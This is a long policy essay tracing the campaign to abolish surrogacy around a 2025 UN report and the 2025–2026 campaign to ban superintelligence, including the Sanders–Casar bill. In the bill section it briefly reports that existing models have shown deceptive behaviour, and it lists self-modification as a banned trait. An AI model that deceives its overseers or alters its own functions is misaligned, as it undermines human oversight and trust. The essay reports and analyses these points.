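Alsalem is the UN's special rapporteur on violence against women and girls, an independent expert appointed by the Human Rights Council. Her recommendations are not binding. She had already denounced prostitution and pornography as the commodification of women. For the surrogacy report, she received about 120 submissions and consulted 78 people, including surrogates, intended parents, doctors and surrogacy agency staff.

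Many of the groups that sent submissions would not have appeared together in public. Alsalem cites the Swedish Women's Lobby, a French lesbian group and the British campaign Nordic Model Now, as well as Lahl's center, the conservative Heritage Foundation and ADF International. ADF International is the global arm of Alliance Defending Freedom, an American Christian legal organisation that helped draft the Mississippi abortion law at issue when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Alsalem also cites Carmel Shalev, who had defended surrogacy contracts in the 1980s, for evidence that doctors in Nepal delivered surrogates' babies by caesarean section whether or not the women needed one.

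Alsalem takes most of her material on pressure and inequality from feminist groups, including the complaint that agencies present surrogacy to women as a test of their love and solidarity. For the claim that commercial surrogacy amounts to selling a child, she relies mainly on the conservative groups ADF International and the Heritage Foundation and on an article by the legal scholar Adeline Allen. Feminist and conservative groups had filed separate briefs on the same side in the Baby M case, but this time Alsalem, a UN official, combined their arguments.

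Alsalem writes that most surrogates worldwide have lower incomes than the people who hire them, and that some have reportedly received as little as 10 percent of what the clients paid. She describes contracts that let clients watch a surrogate by camera, restrict her movements or demand that she abort one of several fetuses. In Georgia, a criminal ring reportedly confined at least 100 women and took their eggs. Argentine prosecutors used the term "reduction to servitude" for the conditions of some poor women whom recruiters had found on social media.

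Like Gena Corea's testimony in Pittsburgh in 1987, these cases show how badly surrogacy and egg selling can go wrong but not how often they do. Confining women and taking their eggs is already a crime. Alsalem also gives an example of the harm a ban can do. Cambodia prohibits surrogacy, and its authorities reportedly detained surrogates and made them give birth in handcuffs. She concludes from such cases that the law should never punish the woman.

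Her medical evidence, which includes the Ontario study of severe complications, is stronger. She is less even-handed about psychological harm. She reports that in one body of research 35 percent of surrogates had difficulty giving up the baby, and that a study of 50 women in India found more depression among surrogates. But she warns readers about the methods of a study that followed surrogates for ten years and found no change in their well-being. She uses the 2016 review of 55 studies to show that the research is weak, but does not mention that the review found little sign of serious psychological harm.

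### The case for regulation

Alsalem needed to show that regulation could not prevent these abuses, because otherwise her evidence would support better rules as much as a ban. In submissions, the anti-trafficking group La Strada International argued that oversight would lower the risk of trafficking, and Amnesty International and others argued that regulation would reduce harm. Alsalem replied in one sentence that the evidence did not support their conclusions, citing only a submission from another campaign group, Voices of Israeli Sex Trade Survivors.

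Elsewhere she argues more convincingly that surrogacy agencies and their clients look for the cheapest country with the fewest restrictions, so strict rules in one country send the business to another. She adds that Greece regulates surrogacy, yet traffickers have reportedly brought foreign women there to act as surrogates. But bans also send couples abroad, as they have in France and Spain. Her argument therefore supports an international rule over a national one, but it doesn't show that the rule should be a ban.

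Inter Press Service (2025) reported that critics thought blanket bans could harm the women Alsalem wanted to protect. Her own report gives the critics some support. Clinics in China may not provide surrogacy, but the report describes underground laboratories there whose staff gave women code numbers, classed them as "high-end" or "low-end" products and priced their eggs to match. Defenders of a ban can reply that people running a wealthy trade will break any rules, including those of a regulated market. Neither side has good data on how large the illegal trade would be under a ban or under regulation.

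### Her legal argument

No human rights treaty deals directly with surrogacy, so Alsalem built her case from treaties on other subjects. An additional protocol to the Convention on the Rights of the Child defines the sale of a child as any transaction that transfers a child to another person for payment. She argues that commercial surrogacy fits this definition, because nobody would pay for the pregnancy if the surrogate were going to keep the baby. The New Jersey Supreme Court had reasoned similarly from the Sterns' payment terms.

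Maud de Boer-Buquicchio, a former special rapporteur on the sale of children, had found in 2018 that commercial surrogacy, as usually practised, was a sale of children. But she thought intended parents could lawfully pay a surrogate for the pregnancy alone if she was the legal mother at birth, had no duty to hand over the baby and kept the money whether or not she did. Few intended parents would accept those terms, but her view leaves room for a paid system and Alsalem's does not. Opponents who cite both women, as in an article by Angelus News, tend not to mention the difference.

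Alsalem also argues that a surrogate's consent cannot make the practice acceptable. She cites the UN's protocol against human trafficking, which makes a victim's consent irrelevant, though for adults only where the trafficker has used means such as force, deception or abuse of a vulnerable position. If a surrogate is desperate or deceived, this answers the objection that women should be free to choose surrogacy, but it does not if she is well informed and has an adequate income. To cover that case, Alsalem has to rely on her argument that human dignity rules out treating women and children as objects or commodities, whatever a contract says.

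### What she recommended

Alsalem asked states to eradicate surrogacy "in all its forms" and to adopt a binding treaty against it. In the meantime, she said, they should apply the Nordic model for prostitution, which Sweden introduced in 1999, to surrogacy. Governments would penalise clients, clinics and agencies, ban advertising and help women leave the business, but would not punish surrogates. At a UN briefing on October 10, 2025, recorded in *UN / SURROGACY GENDER VIOLENCE*, she said that surrogates "must be treated as victims".

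Alsalem also proposed that the woman who gives birth should be the legal mother and have a set period to decide whether to give up the child. Anyone else who then wanted to become the child's parent would have to adopt through a court, after the usual suitability checks. These proposals would have given Mary Beth Whitehead most of what she wanted. They owe much more to feminism than to Catholic doctrine, since Alsalem does not object to IVF or to the destruction of embryos. She condemns clients who force a surrogate to have an abortion, and religious conservatives can agree with her without sharing her reasons.

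Alsalem's proposal for children is harder to defend. If the surrogate does not keep the baby, the authorities would treat the child as an unaccompanied minor and arrange alternative care, preferably in a family, until adoption. A biological father's partner might be allowed to adopt. Alsalem argues in the same report that taking newborns from the women who bore them can damage a baby's emotional development. Temporary care followed by adoption could add a second separation.

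### The declaration of June 2026

Religious conservatives welcomed the report even though it had little religion in it. Alsalem and ADF International appeared together at an event Italy hosted in New York on October 8, 2025, according to ADF International's *UN Expert Calls to Globally Prohibit Surrogacy in Landmark Report* (2025). ADF had also helped organise a letter in which more than 220 non-governmental organisations from 40 countries called for a coordinated international response to surrogacy.

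On June 22, 2026, Italy, Chile, Cameroon and the Holy See hosted the launch of a political declaration against surrogacy at the UN in Geneva. Giorgio Mazzoli of ADF International moderated the event. The fullest official account of the text is *Intervento della Ministra per la Famiglia, la Natalità e le Pari Opportunità* (Roccella, 2026), the speech Italy's family minister gave at the launch. She said the states that joined were committing to support an international moratorium on surrogacy and to begin developing a legal framework "to abolish surrogacy worldwide".

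According to ADF International's *Landmark Declaration Calls for International Moratorium on Surrogacy* (2026), the declaration condemns the commodification of human life and of women's reproductive capabilities, and the deliberate separation of children from the women who bore them. It also refers to medical risks, coercion, trafficking and stateless children. Alsalem told the meeting that the states joining the declaration recognised that the problem went beyond commercial arrangements.

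ADF's press release mentions "signatories" but does not list them. Italy and Chile led the initiative and Argentina took part in the event, but this does not show that any of them signed. Nearly three weeks after the launch, Italy had still not made the declaration public, according to an article in ZENIT (2026) by the Center for Family and Human Rights, a conservative Catholic group that lobbies at the UN. Governments that wanted to join or object could therefore judge the initiative only from speeches and press releases.

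The speakers gave a familiar mixture of reasons. The Holy See's representative, Archbishop Ettore Balestrero, said that every child has a right to a "fully human" origin and that surrogacy distorts the family, much as *Donum Vitae* had argued in 1987. Ursula Basset, an adviser to Argentina's justice ministry, said she would believe in altruistic surrogacy when a rich woman carried a child for a poor one, an objection that the socialist feminists of the 1980s could also have made.

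The participating governments were much less politically varied than the reasons given for a ban. Italy, Chile and Argentina all had governments on the right. No account of the launch mentions Spain, whose Socialist-led government classes surrogacy as violence against women and had tightened its own rules the year before. Sweden's feminist opponents of surrogacy had no visible part in the launch either.

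### A moratorium with several meanings

The organisers described the moratorium in different ways. In the Catholic Herald article *The tide on surrogacy is turning*, Mazzoli writes that it would suspend surrogacy while states strengthened their own laws and worked towards a treaty banning it in all its forms. On this account, the moratorium would last until a permanent ban replaced it. Chile's representative, Felipe Kipreos Palau, called it a "prudent and responsible measure" that would allow time for stronger safeguards and coordinated laws. Some supporters of regulated surrogacy could accept that description.

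In September 2026 the Center for Bioethics and Culture, Lahl's organisation, gave a third version, writing that the initiative asked for a pause while governments investigated how surrogacy affects human rights. An investigation might find unpaid surrogacy in Canada or paid surrogacy in New York acceptable, but Roccella had already committed the signatories to abolition.

This ambiguity may help the organisers to recruit undecided states, and it postpones a quarrel about the final goal. The 2002 letter to the US Senate had a similar weakness, because its signers did not say who would decide when the halt should end. But those signers wanted time to gather evidence, whereas most of the Geneva speakers had already made up their minds. A government that wanted a pause to study the matter would have good reason to ask what findings could end it.

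Like the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning, the text is not binding, but it never went to the General Assembly as the declaration did. A moratorium would matter most in places where clinics serve foreign clients, such as California, Georgia and Ukraine, but none of the governments that could enforce one there publicly took part in the launch.

### What 26 governments objected to

Alsalem presented her next report, on violence against mothers, to the Human Rights Council later that afternoon. She described surrogates as mothers at particular risk. She also asked states to keep words that refer specifically to women and mothers, and repeated a phrase she often uses, "you cannot protect what you cannot define".

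Ireland answered on behalf of 26 of the EU's 27 member states. Its representative said that "international human rights law does not define motherhood", according to ZENIT. She added that narrowing who counts as a mother risked "erasing diverse realities" and would reinforce stereotypes that contribute to discrimination and violence. Canada and Mexico raised similar concerns. Mexico's representative asked how the report took account of women of "sexual diversity".

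The quoted words concern the definition of a mother in Alsalem's report, which was the subject of the debate. They do not show opposition to the moratorium, as ZENIT presents them, or resistance to stricter rules on surrogacy, as Deseret News (2026) does. The 26 states could hardly have agreed on surrogacy in any case. Agence Europe's *Recognition of parenthood* reports that EU justice ministers were still arguing about it in Luxembourg just over two weeks earlier, after more than 30 technical meetings on a law to make each country recognise parenthood established in another. The 26 included France, Germany and Spain, which do not allow surrogacy, and Slovakia, whose constitution already banned it and recognised only two sexes.

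The Dutch delegate, for example, aligned her country with the EU statement but took much of the report seriously. In the Kingdom of the Netherlands' *Interactive Dialogue with the Special Rapporteur on Violence against Women and Girls*, she expressed deep concern at the report's findings on discrimination against mothers at work and on unpaid care.

Italy was the only EU member state outside the common position. Its representative thanked Alsalem for her work and said that supporting motherhood was essential to women's freedom to decide whether and when to have children. A year earlier, Alsalem had presented a report on sex-based violence that described women and girls as distinct biological and legal categories. In the debate on that report, the EU had stressed the need for a gender perspective and Italy had aligned itself with the EU, according to *Interactive Dialogue with the Special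 Rapporteur on violence against women and girls* (2025), from Italy's Permanent Mission in Geneva. Italy's campaign on surrogacy had since given it a reason to support Alsalem publicly.

### Does human rights law define a mother?

The definition at issue had already appeared in Alsalem's surrogacy report. She wrote that in international human rights law a mother is "a female of childbearing ability" who gives birth to a child. In *Who is a mother under international human rights law?* (2026), Başak Çalı, a professor of international law at Oxford, argues that no such definition exists. She traced Alsalem's wording to another of Alsalem's reports and to a clause in the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights that promises mothers special protection around childbirth.

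That clause does not say who a mother is. Çalı wrongly calls it the only mention of mothers in a UN human rights treaty. The Convention on the Rights of the Child requires health care for mothers before and after birth, but it does not define "mother" either, so her main point holds. She argues that a rapporteur may propose a definition but not present it as existing law.

Alsalem has a better source for part of her claim in the 1993 Hague Convention on intercountry adoption. It allows a mother to consent to an adoption only after her child is born, which makes sense only if the woman who gives birth is a mother. That does not mean nobody else can be one. Adoptive mothers have not given birth to their children, and in May 2025 Italy's Constitutional Court allowed the partner of a lesbian who conceives through IVF to register as a mother.

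To oppose surrogacy, Alsalem needed only to claim that a surrogate is a mother. She could have asked states to recognise every woman who gives birth as the child's legal mother, as she did in one of her recommendations, without mentioning adoption or biological sex. Many of the states that objected in Geneva already apply that rule in domestic law.

Alsalem's supporters would answer that the wider definition is part of her case against surrogacy. She refuses to call surrogates "gestational carriers" because she thinks the phrase hides that they are women, and she thinks laws written in neutral language make the harm harder to see. This is a reason to call surrogates "women" and "mothers", but a weaker reason to deny the word "mother" to anyone else.

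### How the dispute divides feminists

Some feminists, often called gender-critical, hold that the law should define women by biological sex and that treating transgender women as women weakens protections for women. Many of them also want to abolish surrogacy. They connect the two issues because they believe that in both, people ignore women's bodies to satisfy someone else's wishes. The writer Kajsa Ekis Ekman, who supplied arguments against surrogacy in Sweden, later wrote a book attacking new definitions of womanhood. Activists have often prevented her from speaking in public because of it.

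Opposition to transgender politics gave gender-critical feminists and religious conservatives a second common cause. In France, Marguerite Stern, a former member of the radical protest group Femen, and Dora Moutot found that conservative publications would print their criticism of transgender politics when others would not. Lahl's center released a film in 2021 criticising medical treatment for transgender children. Agreeing on both subjects gives the allies more reason to stay together, and they are used to being attacked together.

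The same development drives away feminists who oppose surrogacy but support transgender rights, such as Gloria Steinem, who fought New York's surrogacy bill. The clearest example is Spain, where parliament passed two laws on the same day in February 2023. One was an abortion reform that classed surrogacy as violence against women, and the other lets people change their legal sex by declaration. Irene Montero, the left-wing equality minister, championed both. The philosophers Amelia Valcárcel and Alicia Miyares, who had led feminist opposition to surrogacy, campaigned against the second law because they thought it removed sex as a basis for protecting women.

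Montero and Miyares could both have signed a treaty that only banned hiring surrogates, but they could not have agreed on one that also defined "woman". Only part of Alsalem's case against surrogacy depends on biological sex, but she is now so closely identified with one side of the dispute over that definition that any initiative she endorses is likely to lose support on the other.

Mainstream feminist organisations also objected to Alsalem's report on mothers. The Center for Reproductive Rights, a leading abortion-rights legal organisation, spoke for ten groups, including ILGA World, a federation of LGBTQ organisations, and the Global Alliance Against Traffic in Women. In the Center's *HRC62*, they said that defining women exclusively as mothers "reduces women to their reproductive role". Alsalem had made almost the same complaint about surrogacy the year before. Their criticism is not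 quite fair, since she defined mothers as women but did not say that all women are mothers. Make Mothers Matter's *Landmark UN report highlights violence against mothers* makes this reply, pointing out that motherhood is one of many roles women play.

The critics had more reason to worry about who welcomed the report. The Order of Malta's *HRC 62 Statement on violence against women* (2026), by its deputy observer Michel Veuthey, praised Alsalem for treating mothers as "a distinct category of rights holders". A Catholic order and a feminist may both want paid leave and safer childbirth for mothers, but opponents of abortion have long argued that a pregnant woman is already a mother with duties to her child. Harold Cassidy had used the sympathy for Whitehead to make that argument in American courts. Alsalem's definition, under which a woman becomes a mother by giving birth, does not support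 his argument, but pro-choice feminists could still fear that others would quote her report without the definition.

La Manif pour tous spoke in the same debate in Geneva and asked the Council to recognise surrogacy in all its forms as "reproductive exploitation" and human trafficking. It used the vocabulary of French feminists, many of whom had refused to stand beside the movement in Paris in 2021.

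### After Geneva

Alsalem defended abolition at a conference in Melbourne, where she praised the call for a moratorium. Lahl's center wrote in September that her conclusions sounded "remarkably familiar" and pointed to its own films from 2014 and 2018. That month the UN also received a request to recognise surrogacy as a new form of slavery, according to *UN Asked to Recognize Surrogate Motherhood as a New Form of Slavery* (Berdejo, 2026). The argument is that surrogacy gives clients an owner's powers over another person, which is how the 1926 Slavery Convention defines slavery. The Casablanca campaign had already argued this in its submission to Alsalem, citing clients who control a surrogate's diet, medical care and pregnancy.

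Describing surrogacy as slavery makes consent irrelevant, since nobody can agree to be a slave. But slavery is much harder to prove than exploitation. Officials would have to put a woman who has her own lawyer and, under New York's law, makes her own medical decisions in the same category as the women whom traffickers confined in Georgia. Critics of exploitation who would support strict rules for surrogacy like hers and prison for the traffickers may stay out of the campaign because of this comparison.

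The November report in which France's equality council called surrogacy human trafficking also dealt with migrant women, the subject of CIAMS's investigation in 2022.

No negotiations on an abolition treaty are known to have begun. Diplomats have spent much longer on the legal status of children already born to surrogates. The EU has a draft law on parenthood, and the Hague Conference on Private International Law, which writes treaties on cross-border legal disputes, has been discussing a convention on legal parentage that could cover international surrogacy. Alsalem wants states to refuse to recognise anyone without a genetic link to the child as a legal parent on the basis of a surrogacy arrangement, including one made abroad. Roccella told the meeting in Geneva that children already born through surrogacy must never suffer for the decisions of adults. Governments that accept both positions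 will have to decide how to treat couples who return from abroad with a baby born to a surrogate.

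## The left-right campaign against superintelligence, 2025–2026

In October 2025, eight months before Italy and the Holy See launched their declaration against surrogacy, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence, which did not yet exist. The institute is an American non-profit founded in 2014 to reduce large-scale risks from new technologies. Less than a year after the statement, a socialist senator and a former strategist for President Trump spoke at the institute's conference, and Congress had a bill to ban superintelligence.

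### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do so safely and keep control, and the public strongly supports it. An introductory paragraph describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from the campaign group Ekō, which ran the same petition.

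*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the launch announcement now on the Institute's website, lists the best-known signers. Religious signers included the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the pope on AI. Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed from the American right. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, also signed. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose research made modern AI possible, gave the list technical authority.

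The campaign's supporters disagreed about what they were asking for. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Bengio spoke of what scientists must work out to "safely advance toward superintelligence". Moore called building it "immoral" as well as dangerous, and "completely unnecessary". He was talking about machines that nobody knows how to control, so he may have meant that the danger makes it immoral. If he meant that it is wrong in itself, no safety test could satisfy him, though one could satisfy Russell.

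Outside readers mostly took the text as a call for a temporary halt. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called it a "superintelligence moratorium", and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz titled his commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

In a poll the Institute released at the same time, 64 percent of Americans agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, while 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the Institute's president, concluded that 95 percent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The 64 percent figure is a better measure of opposition, because the 95 percent includes people who want more regulation or have no opinion, and they may still want the technology.

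### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In March 2026 the Institute and its allies published a much longer text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) reports that they drafted it at several workshops and finished it after a meeting in New Orleans. It contains 33 principles under five headings, though some reports count 34. One principle repeats the Statement's prohibition with the same two conditions.

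The other principles cover more than superintelligence. The signers want an off-switch on powerful systems, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. They oppose AI monopolies and government bailouts of AI companies. They also say AI should not replace family, friendship, faith communities or local ties.

By November 2026, 908 individuals and 313 organisations had signed. The religious organisations included Moore's Congress of Christian Leaders and the G20 Interfaith Forum Association. The unions included the American Federation of Teachers and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, and the left-wing groups included Public Citizen and Progressive Democrats of America. Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of "a transhumanist project to supplant the human person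 and our families". His institute, which had earlier published an article on how surrogacy was dividing liberal feminists, is the clearest link between this campaign and the older ones, since the signers whom the Future of Life Institute publicised include none of the feminists who led the campaigns against surrogacy and egg sales.

The press release lists the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the largest federation of American unions, as a supporter, but the institute was more guarded in its own statement. It said it supported "the spirit" of the principles, added eight demands, including stronger collective bargaining rights and copyright protection, and warned against accepting that AI adoption is inevitable.

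### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On September 15, 2026, the Future of Life Institute held a "Pro-Human Assembly" in a Washington ballroom. Nearly 300 people attended, according to WKAR's radio report *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026). The speakers and guests included clergy, Hollywood actors, and parents whose children had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont spoke, and Steve Bannon spoke directly after him.

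Sanders and Bannon both attacked the companies' wealth and power. Sanders said regulating AI was neither progressive nor conservative but "as American as apple pie". Bannon said Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs".

Sanders and Bannon disagreed sharply about China. *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026) reported that Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause the development of advanced AI. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party before turning to domestic regulation. He also wanted to deny China American chips and technology. "Take all Chinese nationals out of the labs and back to mainland China," he said.

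It would be hard to carry out both programmes. A treaty would require the two governments to trust each other's reports or inspect each other's laboratories, and Bannon wants to cut those contacts. The programmes also relied on different parts of the government. Sanders was about to introduce a bill, whereas Bannon's measures would mostly need action by the president, who already controls exports of chips and the entry of foreign researchers. The day before the assembly, the president had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX".

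The dispute over China partly crosses left-right lines. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Republican strategist who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, had asked Trump and Xi two weeks earlier for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal, a position much closer to Sanders's than to Bannon's.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced his bill on September 3 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. Sanders introduced the bill in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493, and Casar introduced it in the House the next day as H.R. 10538.

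The sponsors narrowed their definition in those three weeks. The first summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could easily be modified to do so. Some products already on sale arguably met that test. The later press release, reprinted in the Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that exceeds human performance across "most domains", or that is capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

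Even this version covers more than the Statement on Superintelligence. The Statement concerns AI that greatly outperforms all humans, while the bill compares a system with human performance and does not require a large margin. The bill might therefore ban AI that the Statement's signers did not have in mind, such as a system somewhat better than most people in most fields. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* points out that regulators would have to decide when improvements across many abilities became unacceptable.

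The bill would also impose a temporary pause, which would affect companies much sooner than the ban. It covers any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that the head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust every year. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used about twice that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was not already public. On that description, a company might not be able to correct a fault in its own model unless the bill makes an exception for repairs.

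After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before release. The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify their own functions. Researchers have already reported deceptive behaviour in existing models, so the ban could also cover systems far short of superintelligence, depending on how officials applied it.

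A person who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, twice the maximum in Weldon's cloning bill. The sponsors compare this with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate and forfeit intellectual property and other assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The sponsors call this the "corporate death penalty".

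Several people who work in the industry endorsed the bill, including Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Scholz said the most likely outcome on the present path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

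No Republican is known to have co-sponsored it. Yassamin Ansari, another Democrat, joined Casar as an original sponsor, and the headline of Wu (2026), *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, accurately describes its support. Steinhauser said that the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary".

Some Republicans support milder laws. In 2025 the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal proposed S. 2938, which would make developers submit their most powerful models to the Department of Energy for testing. LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the bill's threshold at 10²⁶ operations, ten times that of the Sanders bill, and its fines at $1 million a day or more. In September 2026 ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills, according to ExecutiveGov's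 *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

Opponents of cloning had a bipartisan bill but campaigned separately. Opponents of superintelligence have a joint organisation and joint texts, but only one side has written a bill to ban it.

### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both chambers in the midterm elections. On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency", although only the president can formally declare one. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Sanders's bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends, and Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January.

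Sanders centred his argument on extinction. According to the Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*, he cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will wipe out humanity within a few decades. Curi (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency on Senate floor* that a ban is gaining support among rising progressives, such as Michigan's senator-elect, Abdul El-Sayed.

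The new majority gives the bill a better chance of a hearing, but only a slightly better chance of becoming law. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health and labour committee, but his bill went to the Commerce Committee. Most bills, including the earlier cloning bills, need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Trump, who told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", could also veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take two thirds of each chamber, including many Republicans.

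Sanders also pointed to the local ballots in November, when voters passed 46 of 47 measures to restrict data centres. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026) cites a Politico poll in which about two thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The poll supports his case better than the ballots do, because people may vote against a data centre over noise, water or electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

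### Cloning as a precedent

Some people who want to slow AI cite human cloning as evidence that societies can refuse a technology. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The signers wrote that "society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society", and gave "human cloning, human germline modification, gain-of-function research, and eugenics" as examples in a footnote.

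Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, had made a similar argument in a December 2022 essay, "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI". She listed the cloning and genetic manipulation of humans among the technologies people had held back from. She wrote that countries had barely pursued genetic manipulation, even though it might have made them more competitive and they had no explicit agreement against it.

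The campaign's later texts drop the comparison with cloning, which neither the Statement nor the Declaration mentions. The bill's sponsors prefer to talk about weapons. Grabien's *We Should Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pursue International Agreements* records Casar comparing the agreements he wants with those of the Cold War.

They may be wise to do so, because cloning is a weaker precedent than the 2023 letter suggests. Neither Congress nor the UN ever passed a binding ban. Reproductive cloning was dangerous, few people wanted it, and many countries outlawed it. Research cloning had scientists and companies behind it, and it went ahead wherever the law allowed. This shows that people can hold back from something hardly anyone wants, but stopping an industry that has already attracted enormous investment is much harder.

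### Permanent ban or moratorium

During the cloning fight, religious conservatives wanted a permanent ban and many progressives preferred a moratorium on research. In the AI campaign, the positions are almost reversed. Moore and Kim signed a prohibition with conditions for lifting it, while Sanders and Casar want a prohibition with no end date.

Sanders's main argument to the Senate was that the experts' fears might be misplaced but that he would "rather be safe than sorry". That argument supports a halt until someone shows that the technology is safe, which is what the Statement requests, but it does not quite justify a permanent halt.

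Sanders has a better argument for a permanent ban, taken partly from the pope. *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet Інше ТВ, summarises an essay he wrote for *The Atlantic* in October. He quoted an encyclical of May 2026 in which Leo XIV condemned a view of human beings as data, parts of a machine or commodities, and wrote that nothing must ever replace or surpass humanity. If that is right, superintelligence would be unacceptable even if it were proven safe. Sanders also attacked transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to go beyond human nature, which Toscano had denounced in March. Progressives in the earlier campaigns usually tried to keep their arguments separate from the Vatican's.

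Nobody has said who would decide that the Statement's conditions had been met, a gap it shares with the 2002 letter to the Senate and the Geneva moratorium. The bill is more precise, because its pause ends once the new department has staff and rules. But the president would choose the head of that department. A president who wanted rapid development could have the posts filled quickly and lenient rules written, while one who opposed AI could prolong the pause by leaving the posts empty. A later Congress could also repeal the permanent ban, as New York and Michigan repealed their bans on paid surrogacy.

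### Disputes over scope

The dispute over research cloning stopped the Senate from banning even reproductive cloning. The Sanders bill carries a similar risk, since it combines a ban on superintelligence, which does not exist, with a pause on systems like those that companies now sell. Casar seemed aware of this risk when he told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and praised AI's potential for medical breakthroughs.

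The sponsors could attract more votes by keeping only the ban on superintelligence. But Weldon's objection to the narrower cloning ban would then apply, because a company allowed to build ever more capable systems could cross the legal line before anyone, including its own engineers, noticed. The clause on precursor characteristics is meant to stop developers earlier, and it would probably be the most disputed part of any compromise.

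A compromise should still be easier than it was in 2002, when abortion opponents rejected the narrower ban because they saw it as an order to destroy cloned embryos. The bill against superintelligence also provides for destroying what it prohibits, but few of its supporters would see that as killing. In his essay, Sanders counts an Anthropic co-founder's efforts to persuade religious leaders that AI may be conscious among the plans he finds absurd. An opponent of superintelligence would have no moral reason to vote against a bill that did only half of what this one does.

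The campaigners have to worry that a weak law would replace a strong one. If Congress required only testing, companies could say that the problem was solved. That risk is a tactical reason to hold out, which Sanders can weigh against the benefits of a smaller step. He is not known to have said what he would accept.

### What the signers understood

Several signers of Rifkin's cloning petition later regretted signing it, but the Statement on Superintelligence is much harder to misread. It is short, its subject is clear, and a definition appears directly above it. No prominent signer is known to have withdrawn.

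The Statement is only thirty words long, so signers can agree to it and still expect different laws. Russell denies that it is a ban, so it would be awkward for Sanders to present his own signature as support for S. 5493. Signing the longer Declaration is even weaker evidence of a signer's views on superintelligence, because that is only one of its 33 principles and a teachers' union may have joined mainly to protect children.

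In November 2025, as head of Microsoft's AI division, Mustafa Suleyman set up a team to build what he calls "humanist superintelligence", and his name is now among the four at the top of the Declaration. Presumably he thinks that Microsoft can meet the conditions, or that the clause does not cover his kind of system. Either way, his signature suggests that the clause may not restrict the companies much.

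### The other causes

In Slovakia, parties that wanted a surrogacy ban put it in a constitutional package that liberal opponents of surrogacy could not support. The Declaration avoids this problem because it does not mention abortion, immigration or the definition of sex, and it has no clause on China. A union can read "shared prosperity" as a call for higher wages, while a church can read the clause on family and faith communities as a defence of religious life.

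Its clause on legal personhood comes closest to the decades-old disagreement between progressives and Catholics over whether an embryo deserves to be treated as a person. The signers agree that the law must not treat AI systems as persons and that nobody should design systems that would deserve personhood, but they do not say what would make a being deserve it.

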